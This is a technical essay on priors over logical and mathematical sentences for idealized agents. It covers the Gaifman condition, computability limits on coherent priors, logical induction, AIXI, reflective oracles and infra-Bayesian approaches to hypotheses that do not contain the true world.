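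An agent with these probabilities could not learn anything, because every sentence starts at 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore repeat the construction with different empirical starting points and average the results. One complete theory might start from "raven 1 is black" and another from "raven 1 is not black". Seeing the raven's color then shifts probability from one theory to the other, which also changes the probability of every other sentence on which they disagree.

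They also prove that no coherent prior is computable. Suppose a program could calculate the probabilities to any desired accuracy.

1. Take the first sentence on the list, A. P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1, so at least one of them is positive. The program calculates both more and more accurately until it finds one that is, and accepts that sentence.
2. Take the next sentence, B. The probability that B is true together with the accepted sentence, and the probability that "not B" is, add up to a positive number. The program again finds one that is positive, accepts B or "not B" accordingly, and carries on through the list.
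3. The accepted sentences never contradict Peano arithmetic or one another, because a contradictory combination has probability 0. The program therefore lists a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic.
4. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, no program can do that.

A program also cannot approximate a coherent prior from below, although it can approximate the Solomonoff prior this way. If it could, its rising estimates of P(not A) would give falling estimates of P(A), because P(A) is 1 − P(not A). With both rising and falling estimates of P(A), the program could calculate P(A) to any accuracy. This argument does not apply to the Solomonoff prior, because that prior is only a semimeasure.

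Mercier and colleagues think a limit-computable prior is of little use to finite beings, for whom "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit of infinitely many observations, but they usually know how fast the error shrinks. No program can compute a bound on how fast it shrinks for this prior, because such a bound would make the prior computable.

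### What standard numbers cost

An agent that assigns probabilities to sentences can consider a hypothesis that the Solomonoff prior leaves out, namely that the aliens' box answers "stops" for exactly those programs that stop. Let H be the conjunction of this hypothesis and the axioms of ACA0, a two-sorted theory that proves the same statements about numbers as Peano arithmetic. ACA0 has finitely many axioms, so H is a single sentence. H is also consistent, so a coherent prior can give it a positive probability.

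The content of the agent's belief in H depends on whether its probabilities satisfy the Gaifman condition. Suppose the box wrongly outputs "stops" for the machine that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. The axioms do not refute this output, so without the condition the agent can keep believing H and expect the machine to stop at some step it has not yet reached. An agent that satisfies the condition was already certain that the machine would never stop, so it rejects H immediately. However, not even a limit-computable procedure can produce such an agent's beliefs.

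Under full second-order semantics, Dedekind's axioms imply every true sentence of arithmetic. An agent that gives probability 1 to all their consequences therefore assigns arithmetic sentences the same probabilities that the Gaifman condition would require, so its prior can't be limit-computable either. An agent that gives probability 1 only to what it can derive from them by the usual rules of proof can have a limit-computable prior, but it can also doubt that the machine runs forever.

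The Gaifman condition is weaker than full semantics in one respect, because it can fix the numbers without fixing which sets of numbers exist. An agent could satisfy the condition for numbers and still give the continuum hypothesis a probability of 1/2, by dividing its probability between models that have the same standard numbers but different sets. Such a prior would be one way to represent Feferman's position that arithmetic is definite and the continuum is not.

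Perhaps an agent could satisfy only part of the condition. In 2013 Will Sawin and Demski studied agents that become certain of every true sentence of the simplest universal kind, such as "this program never stops". According to *New report*, a 2014 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit group that works on the theory of AI alignment, they proved that such an agent, if it is coherent, must give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short true sentences one level up. "This program stops on every input" is a sentence of that level. A short argument shows why the problem arises for any limit-computable P:

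1. If the agent is certain of every true "never stops" sentence, it is also certain of every true sentence of the form "there is an input on which this program never stops", since each of these follows from one of the simpler sentences.
2. Every false sentence of the form "this program stops on every input" therefore has probability 0.
3. Suppose every true sentence of that form had a positive probability. Then such a sentence would be true exactly when there is a number k, and a stage in the approximation of P, such that all later estimates of the sentence's probability are above 1/k.
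4. That condition has the form "there is … such that for all …", whereas "stops on every input" has the form "for all … there is …". Post's theorem implies that no condition of the first form picks out exactly the programs that stop on every input. Some true sentence of this kind therefore has probability 0.

The agent would be certain that a particular program runs forever on some input when in fact it halts on every input, and no evidence could change its mind. That seems worse than never becoming certain that the contradiction-searching machine runs forever. An agent that leaves out the Gaifman condition altogether can at least remain uncertain about both questions.

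### Random theories

Demski's 2012 prior is defined by a random process that builds a theory. The process repeatedly draws a first-order sentence, with shorter sentences more likely, and adds it to the theory unless it contradicts the sentences already there. The process never ends, and P(A) is the probability that it eventually adds A. A provable sentence can never contradict the others, so it is always added eventually and has probability 1. For any A, the process eventually adds either A or "not A" and never both, so their probabilities add up to 1. Every consistent sentence has a positive probability because it might be drawn first.

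This openness is incompatible with the Gaifman condition. "The machine that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic stops" is consistent with the axioms of ACA0, so Demski's prior gives it a positive probability even after the agent has accepted those axioms. The condition requires a probability of 0. Watching the machine run does not lower this probability, because the agent was already certain that the machine would still be running at each ordinary step.

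No program can carry out the random process exactly, since none can always tell whether a new sentence contradicts the earlier ones. To estimate P(A), Demski's approximation draws a series of random theories and stops extending each one when A or "not A" appears. It searches each theory for contradictions for a limited time, removes a sentence when it finds a contradiction, and allows more time for each new theory. The share of theories that contain A converges to P(A).

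The estimates have to be able to rise and fall, as Demski explained in *prior over assertions* (2009). When the program proves a prediction from a theory, it adds probability to that prediction, and it withdraws that probability if the theory turns out to be contradictory. Demski compared a set of axioms to a machine with a "self-destruct" command that cancels everything it has printed. Each theory can self-destruct only once, so the estimates still converge.

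Demski has changed his view of how this prior compares with Solomonoff's. *Current Probability Ideas* (2011) says it obviously dominates the Solomonoff prior and is perhaps "even more uncomputable". The 2012 paper makes a more careful conjecture about programs that may fill in the bits of a sequence in any order, and that lose all their weight if they give two values for the same bit. Demski thought a prior over these programs and the prior over first-order theories would predict sequences about equally well, in the sense that each one's log-loss is at most a constant multiple of the other's, plus a constant. If so, an agent that moves from programs to first-order theories can state a good deal more, but perhaps not predict much more.

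*Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013) describes a fault that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found in the predictions. Suppose the agent learns that exactly 90% of 10^100 logically unrelated sentences, such as "object 1 is red" and "object 2 is red", are true. It should give each one a probability of about 0.9. But the random process treats each sentence it reaches as a fair coin toss until it has used up all the false ones, which happens after about 2 × 10^99 sentences, and then makes the remaining 8 × 10^99 true. Short sentences tend to come up early, so "object 1 is red" keeps a probability of about 0.5, and the agent is strangely confident that objects with short names are exceptions to the trend.

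### A name for every example

Hutter and colleagues made the opposite choice. They use higher-order logic, which has variables for functions and sets as well as individuals, and interpret it with Henkin semantics to keep the compactness theorem. They apply the Gaifman condition to every type of object. For example, the probability that some set has property F must equal the probability that some set the language can name has F.

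They build the prior from separating models, in which any two different functions that the language can name give different results for some argument that it can also name. The construction lists all the sentences that have a separating model and picks one such model for each. The ith model gets weight 1/(i(i+1)), so the weights add up to 1. P(A) is the total weight of the models in which A is true.

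Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior can learn every general claim that has a separating model if and only if it satisfies the Gaifman condition and gives positive probability to every sentence with a separating model. Their prior does both, so it would learn that all ravens are black. However, no program can decide which sentences have separating models, and the theorem of Mercier and colleagues shows that such a prior is not even definable in arithmetic once the agent accepts the axioms for numbers. Hutter and colleagues describe how an agent might use the prior step by step, but they call the agent "fictitious" because it cannot carry out many of the steps.

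The condition's effect also depends on which names the language contains. Hutter and colleagues give an example of a model in which every ordinary number has property B but one extra number lacks it. The condition normally rules this model out, because no expression in the language names the extra number. If the language includes an operator that means "the one and only x such that", then "the one and only number that lacks B" names the extra number. The condition then allows the model, and the agent can no longer learn from ordinary numbers that every number has B. Hutter and colleagues leave the operator out for this reason.

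The condition also does not lead to full semantics. The language has only countably many names for sets, and a countable collection of sets can satisfy the condition. An agent with this prior can write second-order hypotheses and be certain that its numbers are the standard ones, but its quantifier "every set" may still leave out most sets of numbers.

### A prior that describes its own probabilities

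Tarski's theorem prevents a language from defining its own truth, but a language may still be able to describe its own probabilities. In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a coherent agent can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

One approach adds a symbol for P, the agent's probability function, to the language and requires that if P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the agent is certain that it does. The test case is a sentence G that is true exactly when P(G) is less than 1/2, a probabilistic version of "this sentence is false".

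- If P(G) were less than 1/2, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain of G. P(G) would then be 1.
- If P(G) were more than 1/2, the agent would be certain that G is false. P(G) would then be 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 1/2, there is no contradiction. The agent is certain that P(G) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and between 0.4999 and 0.5001, but it cannot tell whether P(G) is slightly below 1/2.

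A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some coherent assignment meets the requirement for all sentences at once.

This loophole is also incompatible with the Gaifman condition. The agent gives probability 1/2 to "P(G) is less than 1/2". If the background theory includes ordinary facts about real numbers, the agent is certain that any such shortfall is more than 1/n for some whole number n. But for each ordinary n (1, 2, 3 and so on), it gives probability 0 to P(G) falling short of 1/2 by more than 1/n. An agent that describes its own probabilities in this way must therefore give positive probability to n being nonstandard, meaning larger than every ordinary number.

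The 2013 theorem shows that such an assignment exists but does not give a way to approximate it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, gives a limit-computable version that is accurate about its own defining formula. The definition searches for a proof that the probabilities will not behave in some particular way and, if it finds one, makes them behave that way. A consistent background theory therefore cannot prove anything informative about them. The post acknowledges that this weakens the main reason for wanting such a distribution, which is to let an agent reason about itself.

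### Beliefs that become coherent over time

A coherent agent is certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience. Coherent probabilities are therefore a poor model of mathematicians, who often think a conjecture is likely before they have a proof. Logical uncertainty became a technical field when researchers began to look for good probabilities that a program could assign before a proof is available.

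*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contains a simple test, which is to assign a probability to the claim that 3^^^3, the enormous tower of 3s in Dai's Berry argument, begins with the digit 1. Calculation would settle the claim, so a coherent agent would give it probability 1 or 0, but nobody is likely ever to do the calculation. Since 3^^^3 is a power of 3, and about 30.1% of powers of 3 begin with 1, 0.301 seems the only sensible answer.

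Their algorithm finds such answers by searching for a short program that picks out a reference class, a set of sentences containing the one in question. It counts how many earlier members of the class turned out to be true, then checks whether any other short program picks out part of the class with a clearly different frequency of true sentences. If none does, the frequency in the class becomes the sentence's probability. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probabilities approach the right value on every sequence of sentences whose truth values no fast program can distinguish from tosses of a biased coin. The algorithm is not designed to be coherent, even in the long run.

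Researchers then tried to combine the two goals. A post in the series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* set the goal of finding a computable method whose probabilities for logically related sentences fit together more and more closely. It left open whether such a method could also pass the general version of the Benford test. Another post in the series achieved the increasingly close fit by modifying Demski's prior to draw programs at random instead of sentences.

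Scott Garrabrant and others went much further in *Logical Induction* (2016). Their reasoner publishes new probabilities every day and treats each one as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The prices must prevent any efficient trading strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices ignored a pattern, such as about 30.1% of powers of 3 beginning with the digit 1, a trader could exploit the mistake.

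A program can calculate each day's prices. This does not conflict with the theorem that no coherent prior is computable, because the prices on any given day are not coherent. The reasoner might price a theorem at 0.6 on day 100 because it has not yet found the proof. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of every sentence converges. The limit is 1 for a provable sentence and 0 for a refutable one, and if two sentences are incompatible, the limit for their disjunction is the sum of their limits. Gaifman's 1964 theorem then implies that the limiting prices define a probability distribution over complete theories.

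The limiting prices are limit-computable by construction, so they cannot satisfy the Gaifman condition if the theory includes arithmetic. Even after infinitely many days, the reasoner's probabilities differ from those of someone who knows that only the standard numbers exist.

| Prior | Language | Gaifman condition? | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaifman and Snir's framework | First-order arithmetic with empirical symbols | Yes | Not definable in arithmetic, though predictions of data can be computable |
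| Random theories | First-order logic | No | Limit-computable |
| Separating models | Higher-order logic, Henkin semantics | Yes | Not definable in arithmetic once the agent accepts axioms for numbers |
| Self-describing probabilities | A theory with arithmetic and a symbol for P | No | Limit-computable in the later version |
| Logical induction | First-order theories whose axioms a program can list | No | Computable each day, limit-computable in the limit |

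Mercier and colleagues still want a computable prior that "learns logically" by conditioning on what it finds out. They suggest no longer requiring the agent to know every theorem, only to be certain of B once it has learned both A and that A implies B. Such an agent must update on proofs as they arrive, so someone who chose which proofs to show it, and in what order, might be able to manipulate its beliefs. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a prior that limits this manipulation. It builds theories from random sentences, much as Demski's does, and any sentence still undecided might be drawn next. The probability of an undecided sentence therefore stays between a fixed minimum and maximum, whatever order the proofs arrive in.

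Mercier and colleagues also note that physics and statistics need real and complex analysis, so a prior for science should probably cover at least second-order arithmetic. They expect this to make accessible probabilities even harder to find. Under the usual rules of proof, the obstacle is the same as in first-order arithmetic, because second-order arithmetic can then be treated as a two-sorted first-order theory whose theorems a program can list. The method that completes Peano arithmetic also completes this theory and gives a limit-computable prior. Under full semantics, a prior that gave probability 1 to every consequence of the axioms would have to be right about every sentence that quantifies over sets of numbers, so it would be even further from computable than the truths of first-order arithmetic.

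## What does each answer imply for research on idealized agents?

No program can compute a coherent prior over the sentences of arithmetic, and no limit-computable coherent prior can satisfy the Gaifman condition. The designer of an idealized agent therefore has to decide which shortcomings to accept. They could restrict the agent to computable hypotheses, have it state hypotheses in a first-order set theory, have it reason as if there were one true mathematical universe, or let it revise the language of its hypotheses. Each choice leaves researchers with a different problem.

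### Four choices for a designer

Researchers who keep to computable hypotheses already have a definition of the ideal agent in AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI extends the Solomonoff prior to programs that respond to the agent's actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that if a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, AIXI's guarantees cover every environment that could physically exist. People who doubt that assumption can rely on dominance instead. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that the universal predictor's bound on log-loss holds for every sequence of observations.

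Researchers still have to build an agent that a computer can run and whose hypotheses can include the agent itself. AIXI is not computable but its hypotheses are, so none of them exactly describes a world that contains another AIXI. An agent like AIXI may misjudge others of its kind, and it can never come to believe that a halting oracle exists.

The second choice is to use a first-order set theory and treat whatever its axioms leave open as logical uncertainty. The agent would then assign a probability to the continuum hypothesis, as it would to any unproved conjecture. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) made logical uncertainty part of MIRI's research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

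This requires researchers to build a prior over sentences that a program can approximate with increasing accuracy. Soares and Fallenstein found none of the priors available in 2014 fully satisfactory. Logical induction has since provided probabilities that a program can compute at each step, but an agent using them never becomes certain of every truth about the natural numbers.

The third choice is to reason as if one true mathematical universe existed, as the defender in Yudkowsky's 2013 dialogue recommends and as Dai's set-theoretic prior assumes. No program can approximate that prior, so researchers would need some other way for an agent to act on it. In practice the agent could prove theorems from its axioms, look for stronger axioms and assign probabilities to the rest, much as a first-order set theorist would. It might spend its time differently, because an agent that believes the continuum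 hypothesis has an answer has a reason to keep looking for the axiom that settles it. If Hamkins is right that there are many universes of sets, that search is wasted effort.

An agent with an open hypothesis language would start with one language and adopt a richer one when it needed to. Its designers have to specify what prompts the change, how much weight the new hypotheses get and what happens to the agent's goals. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the last problem with an agent whose goal is to produce diamond, which its designers define as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent replaces its atomic model of physics with a quantum one, it has to work out what counts as diamond in a theory that describes the world in other terms. A mistake could leave a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal. The main argument for taking this risk is that people seem to revise their own hypothesis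 languages all the time.

### Could an agent notice that its prior is wrong?

Dai argued in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010) that an agent that simply maximizes expected utility using the Solomonoff prior could never come to suspect that its prior or updating rule is wrong, because it judges all evidence by that prior. People, by contrast, started with no concept of probability and developed expected utility, Bayesian updating and the Solomonoff prior, and then some of them began to suspect that the prior and the updating rule were wrong or incomplete.

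Dai found it puzzling that humans are not like this agent, since our ancestors did not need to criticize theories of induction to survive. Perhaps almost every possible mind can do philosophy and the utility maximizer is an oddity, or evolution produced the ability as a side effect of something else, or we were just lucky. Dai's intuition was that the prior is objectively wrong and that a mind unable to see this is defective, but he asked how anyone could check.

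Experience soon outweighs an agent's initial beliefs, but only among hypotheses that start with a positive probability, so the problem won't go away by itself, as one commenter expected it to. A designer also can't solve it by adding the hypothesis "none of the above", because Bayes' theorem requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "none of the above" doesn't determine one.

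Updating doesn't show the agent that all its hypotheses are wrong either, because it only compares them with one another. Suppose an agent starts with two equally probable hypotheses, and the first gives the observed data a probability of one in a million while the second gives it one in a billion. The agent will become 99.9% sure of the first, even if both are badly wrong. The low probabilities aren't enough to show that the hypotheses are wrong, since any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses also has a probability of about one in a million.

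Yudkowsky replied with the dominance defence, which is that the prior covers "all computable ways of predicting the universe". Someone objected that the agent could predict what a human would say about a halting oracle and still think the human mistaken. The agent would adopt the human's predictions if those turned out best, but that wouldn't make it believe its prior is wrong. Yudkowsky later accepted that an agent whose beliefs were sentences of a higher-order logic might make better decisions, though not better predictions, in a world with uncomputable physics.

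Several people instead doubted Dai's claims about humans, suggesting that a person who came to believe in the oracle might be wrong. One commenter also pointed out that a diagonal argument can show that any system of description is missing something, so it gives no reason to prefer one system to another. This is a good objection to replacing the Solomonoff prior with another fixed prior, but Dai argued that people don't seem to have a fixed prior.

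It is harder to say how anyone would know that, because some blind spots might be "self-shadowing", meaning they prevent the person who has them from noticing them. We can list only the philosophical mistakes that people have been able to discover. Dai agreed that we can't be sure we have no such blind spots, but thought a single general ability to philosophize might be enough to overcome them all. Someone else suggested that people rely on many unrelated rules of thumb, which are unlikely to fail all at once. Dai then asked how people decide between the rules when they conflict.

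People can question some assumptions that a Solomonoff agent cannot, but this doesn't show that they can question all of their own. If a brain is in effect a program, Putnam's diagonal construction applies to it, and there are computable patterns that the person will never learn.

In the most constructive reply, Vladimir Nesov proposed weighting the statements of a logical language by their length, whether or not a program could compute what they describe. Dai objected that the language cannot describe a device that decides every sentence of that language. Nesov responded that the language only has to describe what the agent has preferences about, and that when it cannot single out one structure, it can still describe a class containing that structure. He suggested building a prototype in standard logic and extending the language later if necessary.

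This would let researchers start work without first finding a universal language, but they would still need to know which extensions are improvements. In the same discussion, Dai proposed that AIXI put some weight on the Busy Beaver numbers whenever it sees ever larger numbers that no short program explains. He first wrote that this would "surely" be an improvement over all possible uncomputable universes. His critic objected that a rule designed for one unusual environment can make the agent do worse in others that look similar, and Dai soon withdrew the word "surely".

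### Would a superintelligence take uncomputable universes seriously?

In 2025 Dai argued online with Cole Wyeth, a researcher in algorithmic information theory, which grew out of Solomonoff's work. They began with updateless decision theory, Dai's proposal that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. Such an agent needs a view about which universes might exist. Dai was partly motivated by the physicist Max Tegmark's idea that every mathematical structure exists and that our universe is one of them.

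Dai mainly argues that a collection can be simpler than its members. A short program can run every possible program by giving each one a few steps in turn, even though most of those programs are much longer than it is. In the same way, "all mathematical structures" may have a shorter description than our universe alone. Dai also asks why, if there is only one universe, its physical constants happen to allow intelligent life.

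Wyeth objected that, to explain what we observe, the theory has to specify where we are in the collection of universes, which takes roughly as much information as the theory saved. Wyeth also argued that calling the collection simple because a short program generates it is circular, since this assumes that program length is the right measure of what exists. Wyeth thought that agents consider many possible universes because doing so helps them succeed in the actual one, and suspected Dai of mistaking this useful way of reasoning for a feature of reality.

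Asked for a number, Wyeth estimated a probability of roughly 33% that our universe is part of a simulation that runs all programs, or of something like Tegmark's collection. But Wyeth also thought that a superintelligence would probably work out that this is false, mostly by reasoning from evidence we already have, and put the chance of this towards the upper end of the remaining 67%. Dai asked how it could, since no observation seems able to rule the idea out and nobody has even outlined a philosophical argument against it. Wyeth had no such argument either, and said the discussion had moved their intuitions slightly towards Dai's view.

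They also disagreed about what physics shows. Dai saw nothing in nature that looks uncomputable, such as a process that we cannot break down into computable steps. Wyeth weakly suspected that the universe is computable, but answered that an uncomputable universe we could still learn about would look much the same to us, because any theory that people can write down and use for predictions is likely to be computable. Random bits from a physical source with an uncomputable pattern of probabilities might also look to us like ordinary coin tosses. This is a good reply, and it makes the success of computable physics weaker evidence for a computable world than it first appears.

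The 33% is not the probability that the world is uncomputable. The Solomonoff prior already includes the version of the idea in which one program runs all programs, because that is itself a program. Only Tegmark's version might require a wider hypothesis space, and Dai preferred it because it allows uncomputable universes.

### Agents that can model their equals

The truth can fall outside an agent's hypothesis space even if the whole world is computable. If two players each try to predict the other by simulating the other's reasoning, the first simulates the second, who is simulating the first, and neither simulation finishes. Economists call a related difficulty the grain of truth problem, after work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. The problem is to find a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best strategy for a player who believes that the other players' strategies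 come from that class.

Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each strategy in the class they consider cooperates until some chosen round, or until anyone defects, and then defects forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, some strategy in the class is a best reply. But this class works for only one game, which both players know. The class of all strategies doesn't solve the problem, because it is uncountable and so no prior can give every strategy a positive probability.

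Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, construct a class that contains every computable strategy, along with the best replies to every reasonable prior over the class. They use a reflective oracle, a device that Benya Fallenstein and others introduced in 2015. The oracle answers whether a given machine prints 1 with probability greater than p, where the machine may use random bits and consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

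A reflective oracle avoids the usual diagonal contradiction by answering some queries at random. For example, a machine could ask the oracle whether the machine itself is more likely to print 0 or 1, and then print the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. A reflective oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, so the machine prints each digit with probability 1/2, and neither answer is wrong.

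The oracle treats machines that never print anything as if they did, dividing the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. Every hypothesis therefore becomes a proper probability distribution, without the missing probability that makes the Solomonoff prior a semimeasure. The mixture of all these hypotheses then belongs to the class it dominates. Kusum contrasts this with ordinary oracles that always give the same answer. For any of those, the best predictor needs a stronger oracle than its hypotheses use, and the same problem recurs with the stronger oracle.

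Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, and Wyeth and colleagues use this to prove that limit-computable players can learn to play well against one another in any computable game, even if they don't know its rules. Each player uses Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting for a time as if it were true. For any margin, however small, the probability that a player's strategy is within that margin of the best reply tends to 1.

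*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that are part of the universe they model. It compares reflective oracles with a reflective universal inductor. A single reflective oracle can support agents with different priors and lets them plan over an unlimited future, whereas agents that use the inductor can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. But unlike the inductor, the oracle fills in predictions for machines that never halt, which departs from Solomonoff's original idea.

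This does not settle what to do about uncomputable worlds. Wyeth and colleagues note that the vast majority of strategies are not computable by any reasonable standard, and those strategies remain outside the class. Asking a reflective oracle about a program also doesn't reveal whether the program stops. Suppose a machine runs program e and prints 1 if e stops. If e stops, the oracle must report that the machine prints 1 with certainty, but it may give the same report if e runs forever and the machine prints nothing.

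If the agent's oracle is limit-computable, the agent would still assign probability zero to a box that correctly identifies which programs stop on every input. If it assigned a positive probability to the complete string of the box's answers, then from some point on it would give each correct answer a probability above one half, conditional on the earlier answers. One could then compute the rest of the string from the agent's probabilities by always choosing the likelier answer. Those probabilities are limit-computable, so the string would be too, but no limit-computable procedure decides which programs stop on every input.

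*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) still describes the grain of truth problem as open, despite recent progress with reflective oracles. Kosoy and Pathak want a "general and natural" class that contains its own learner. They and Wyeth and colleagues seem to disagree about what counts as a solution. Wyeth and colleagues show that suitable beliefs exist and that a program can approach them in the limit, whereas Kosoy and Pathak are interested in learners that run in reasonable time.

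### Hypotheses about part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy's own approach does not require the true world to be in the hypothesis space. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, presented it in 2020 as infra-Bayesianism (Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*). Each hypothesis describes only some features of the world, so it is a set of probability distributions that fit the description instead of a single distribution. The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward across the set.

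Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* discusses an agent that sees one bit a day. The agent has a correct hypothesis about the even-numbered bits but no idea what governs the odd ones. A Bayesian agent might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If two thirds of them are 0, the agent's prior excludes the truth, and Kosoy points out that it may then fail to learn even the pattern in the even bits. This is because updating weighs each hypothesis by its predictions of all the bits together, so a hypothesis that is slightly wrong about the even bits can overtake the right one by predicting the odd bits better.

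An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of distributions that describes the even bits and allows anything for the odd ones. If the true world is in the set, the agent is guaranteed at least the worst-case reward for that set, even if the odd bits come from an uncomputable source. Filan asked why one could not just average over the set. Kosoy answered that an average is a single distribution, which brings back the original problem.

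Kusum shows that a Bayesian predictor with a reflective oracle can achieve something similar. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis made partly from the predictor's own forecasts:

1. Take a partial model, such as "every even bit repeats the bit before it".
2. Build a comparison hypothesis that follows the model on the even bits and copies the predictor's probabilities on the odd ones.
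3. The reflective class contains the predictor and everything computable from its forecasts, so it contains the comparison hypothesis.
4. By dominance, the predictor's total log-loss exceeds that of the comparison hypothesis by at most a fixed amount. They lose exactly the same on the odd bits, so the whole difference comes from the even ones.

The predictor therefore learns the pattern no matter what produces the odd bits. Step 3 doesn't work for the ordinary Solomonoff predictor, because its forecasts are harder to compute than its hypotheses. Kusum's result also covers models that give only a range for each probability, which are close to infra-Bayesian hypotheses. But the result is about prediction, not about how an agent should prepare for the worst possible odd bits. Kusum's mentors work at AIXI Labs, which Wyeth announced in July 2026.

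Kosoy and Pathak study the decision problem in a simple repeated game. In each round the learner picks an option, an opponent picks any distribution of outcomes that the true hypothesis allows, and the learner sees the outcome and collects a reward. Suppose the true hypothesis implies that option A pays 0.5 on average and option B pays somewhere between 0.4 and 0.9. Someone who knew this would choose A, because B might pay only 0.4. The learner's regret is how far its rewards fall short of 0.5 per round, even if B would have paid 0.9.

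When a game's constraints and rewards are linear and meet some further geometric conditions, a known algorithm runs in polynomial time and has regret that grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is a total regret of about 100 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. The learner may never discover the whole true hypothesis, but it loses nothing by missing constraints that the opponent's choices never reveal. Several small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, which means an efficient algorithm for it would also solve many problems that have no known efficient algorithm. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements agents of this type for finite settings, so theory and software exist for small cases.

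An infra-Bayesian agent could adopt the hypothesis that nobody will ever see a program stop after the aliens' box has answered "never stops". This hypothesis doesn't specify how the box works or what it will answer next. A world with a true halting oracle fits the hypothesis, so the agent could rely on the box in a world that no program describes. But a box that always answered "stops" would fit it too, and the agent would need further hypotheses to distinguish that box from a true oracle.

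Infra-Bayesianism doesn't remove the need to choose a hypothesis space. The hypothesis "anything can happen" includes every world, computable or not, but it guarantees only the reward the agent could get in the worst of them. To do better, the agent needs a hypothesis that describes some useful regularity, and it can only learn regularities that its language can express. Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent cope with an uncomputable world, but it doesn't show how the agent could come to believe a full description of one.

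In Kosoy and Appel's later work, infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent's hypotheses describe the world from outside. The agent then looks for places where its own program is running to work out what it should expect to observe. An ordinary Solomonoff agent predicts its own observations, which can make strange theories look simple. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. The theory that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel goes black takes only a few extra bits to state in terms of what the AI sees. It would be extremely complicated to state in terms of particles and fields, because nothing in physics marks out that camera. A physicalist agent could have beliefs about the box itself, not just the answers it sees, but its designer would still have to decide whether its language can describe a box that no program can imitate.
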